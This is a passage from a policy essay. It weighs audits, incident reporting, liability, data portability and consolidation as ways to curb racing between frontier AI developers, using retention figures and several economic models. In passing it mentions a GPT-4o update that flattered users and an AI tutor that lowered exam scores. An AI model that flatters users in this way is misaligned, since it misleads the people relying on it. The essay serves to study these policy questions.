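Burnat and Davidson find that strong audits can work at any switching cost, which makes audits attractive where lock-in is hard to reduce. Illinois has gone furthest among American states. A law signed in July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. OpenAI published a similar proposal for a federal law in June. It lists audits and comparable safety reports as obligations, but Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that both depend on earlier steps that the proposal does not spell out. An auditor needs an agreed way to measure danger before it can say whether a company has passed.

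California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities.

California's definition of an incident mainly covers catastrophes and loss of control, so it would probably not have included the flattering update to GPT-4o or an AI tutor that lowered exam scores. California also keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries. This protects security, but customers cannot tell which developer had the problem. The reports can help a regulator act, but they do little to help a dissatisfied deployer decide whether to switch developers.

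The penalties are small compared with the value of customers. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is always less than 0.2% of revenue. In the earlier example with 45% retention, a month's delay cost the developer $21.8 million in lost customers and saved it $20 million in expected harm. Even if it were certain to be fined $1 million for releasing early, the developer would still have lost more by waiting.

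Liability can cost a company much more. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim compensation without proving negligence for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost private data. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which helps with the shortage of usable evidence in Burnat and Davidson's model. Manufacturers can also be liable for faults introduced by updates. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses or a year of poor teaching, and businesses cannot use it to recover their losses from a faulty assistant.

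In the United States, liability depends mostly on general state law, as in the cases over GPT-4o. California now bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but families still have to prove that the product caused the harm. Such cases take years, so they will probably influence the next generation of products more than the one in dispute.

### When easier switching could speed up releases

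Egan and colleagues found that switching between paid assistants rose around major model releases. Portability could add to this. If moving a personal history took a minute, a new model could draw away many of a rival's customers in a week, and each developer would have a stronger reason to release first. But those customers could leave just as easily when the next model appeared.

This comparison of the two effects uses the earlier profit of $120 a year per customer, without discounting. Suppose a rival has one million customers and another 500,000 people will choose their first assistant this year. For simplicity, suppose also that a successful release attracts all 500,000 new customers and everyone who leaves the rival during the year.

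| Annual retention | Rival's customers who can be won | Their long-run value | Long-run value of new customers | Total prize | First-year profit from the rival's customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | $120 million | $300 million | $420 million | $24 million |
| 45% | 550,000 | $120 million | $109 million | $229 million | $66 million |
| 20% | 800,000 | $120 million | $75 million | $195 million | $96 million |

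When retention falls from 80% to 20%, a developer can win four times as many of its rival's customers with a release, but each is worth a quarter as much, so the long-run value of taking them stays at $120 million. New customers also become less valuable because they leave sooner, so the total prize falls by more than half. In a market with no new customers, easier switching would leave the long-run prize unchanged.

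The result is different for a company that cannot wait, because the profit available in the first year rises from $24 million to $96 million (last column). A developer that is short of money, or whose managers must meet a user target by December, could therefore hurry more when switching is easy. OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo set a target of that kind. A patient developer has less reason to hurry, especially if the customers it loses this month will come back when its own model is ready.

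These figures assume that profit per customer stays the same. Easier switching would probably force developers to charge less or offer more, which would shrink every prize in the table. It would also leave them with less money, and Trout's review suggests that financial trouble can lead companies to take less care.

In Gan's model, easier switching would slow the race. According to Gan, arriving first may not decide who leads, partly because customers can switch to a later AI model. If portability halved the importance of a head start, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. However, the developers in the model compete for a single prize at the end and earn nothing from customers along the way. The model therefore leaves out any pressure to hurry to win users this year, which portability might increase.

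Rules on defaults can have a similar side effect. A default contract that expires every year gives rivals a regular chance to replace Google, but it also sets a deadline for making their assistants look impressive. A developer that takes three more months to test its assistant might have to wait another year for its next chance. Staggering the expiry dates across phone makers would make missing any one of them less damaging.

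### When fewer developers would race less

Reducing the number of developers can ease racing but conflicts with efforts to limit lock-in. In Gan's model, a race between two developers has a 53% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation sometimes improves welfare.

The first result depends on the assumption, in Gan's main calculations, that the industry's total danger at any given speed is the same however many developers share it. Gan also considers a case in which each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. The reward for racing then peaks at three developers, so each of them may slow down when a fourth joins. In the cases Gan calculates, total risk still rises as the number of developers grows from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

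But a customer who distrusts one of two developers has only one alternative, and that company knows it. Prices could rise, and customers' threats to leave would be less convincing, which in Burnat and Davidson's model leads to less monitoring and mitigation. A merger would also combine two companies' stored histories, so some people who now use both would no longer have a separate assistant ready to switch to. Neither race model includes these losses, because neither includes customers choosing a supplier.

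A merger is also hard to reverse. If regulators allowed a merger in order to reduce racing and later found that the remaining companies neglected safety, breaking up the merged developer could take many years. A limit on speed can expire or change, so it is a less risky way to slow the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also raise the possibility of a public developer that enters the race but proceeds cautiously. If it also sold an assistant, customers would have another option without another company trying to get ahead of everyone. But it would have to stay cautious through elections and under pressure to catch up with foreign rivals. Otherwise, it would just add one more competitor to the race.

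### Combinations that could ease both problems

Portability and a common limit on release speed work better together than separately. The limit prevents developers from winning customers by skipping a required test or waiting period, even when customers can switch easily. Portability keeps the slower pace from protecting the leader. The drug industry's compulsory trials are a partial precedent, but AI models change much faster than medicines, so regulators would have to decide which updates count as a new product.

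Audits would also be more effective if their results were public. A bank that learned its supplier had failed an audit could use its rights under the Data Act to switch to another, which would give rivals a reason to compete on safety. Publishing detailed weaknesses would help attackers, so auditors might release only a grade and a deadline for the company to fix the fault. Developers will try to improve whatever the grade measures, so its value depends on the tests behind it.

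Gan identifies a more radical way to slow a race, in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody could then get ahead, and each developer would bear all the danger its own research added, because that research would move the whole industry forward. Developers would slow down as much as they would under the best common rule, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%. Customers could benefit too, because rival products would probably have similar abilities, but customers would still need to be able to move their personal histories between products.

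In practice, companies would publish late and leave out their most valuable discoveries, so part of the race would remain. The findings would also reach foreign developers and people who want to misuse them, and the model includes neither group. For research on weapons or hacking, publication could create more danger than slowing the race would remove.

No model discussed here includes both developers who choose their speed and customers who choose among developers and decide how closely to watch for faults. Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe races without customers, while Burnat and Davidson describe a customer with only one seller. The case for pairing portability with a common pace therefore relies on combining results from separate models, and one measure might weaken the other in ways that none of these models can capture. Europe's rules could provide some of the missing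 evidence. If the end of exit charges in January 2027 makes business customers more likely to leave, researchers could check whether developers bring their European releases forward, and whether customers leave for safer products or only for newer ones.
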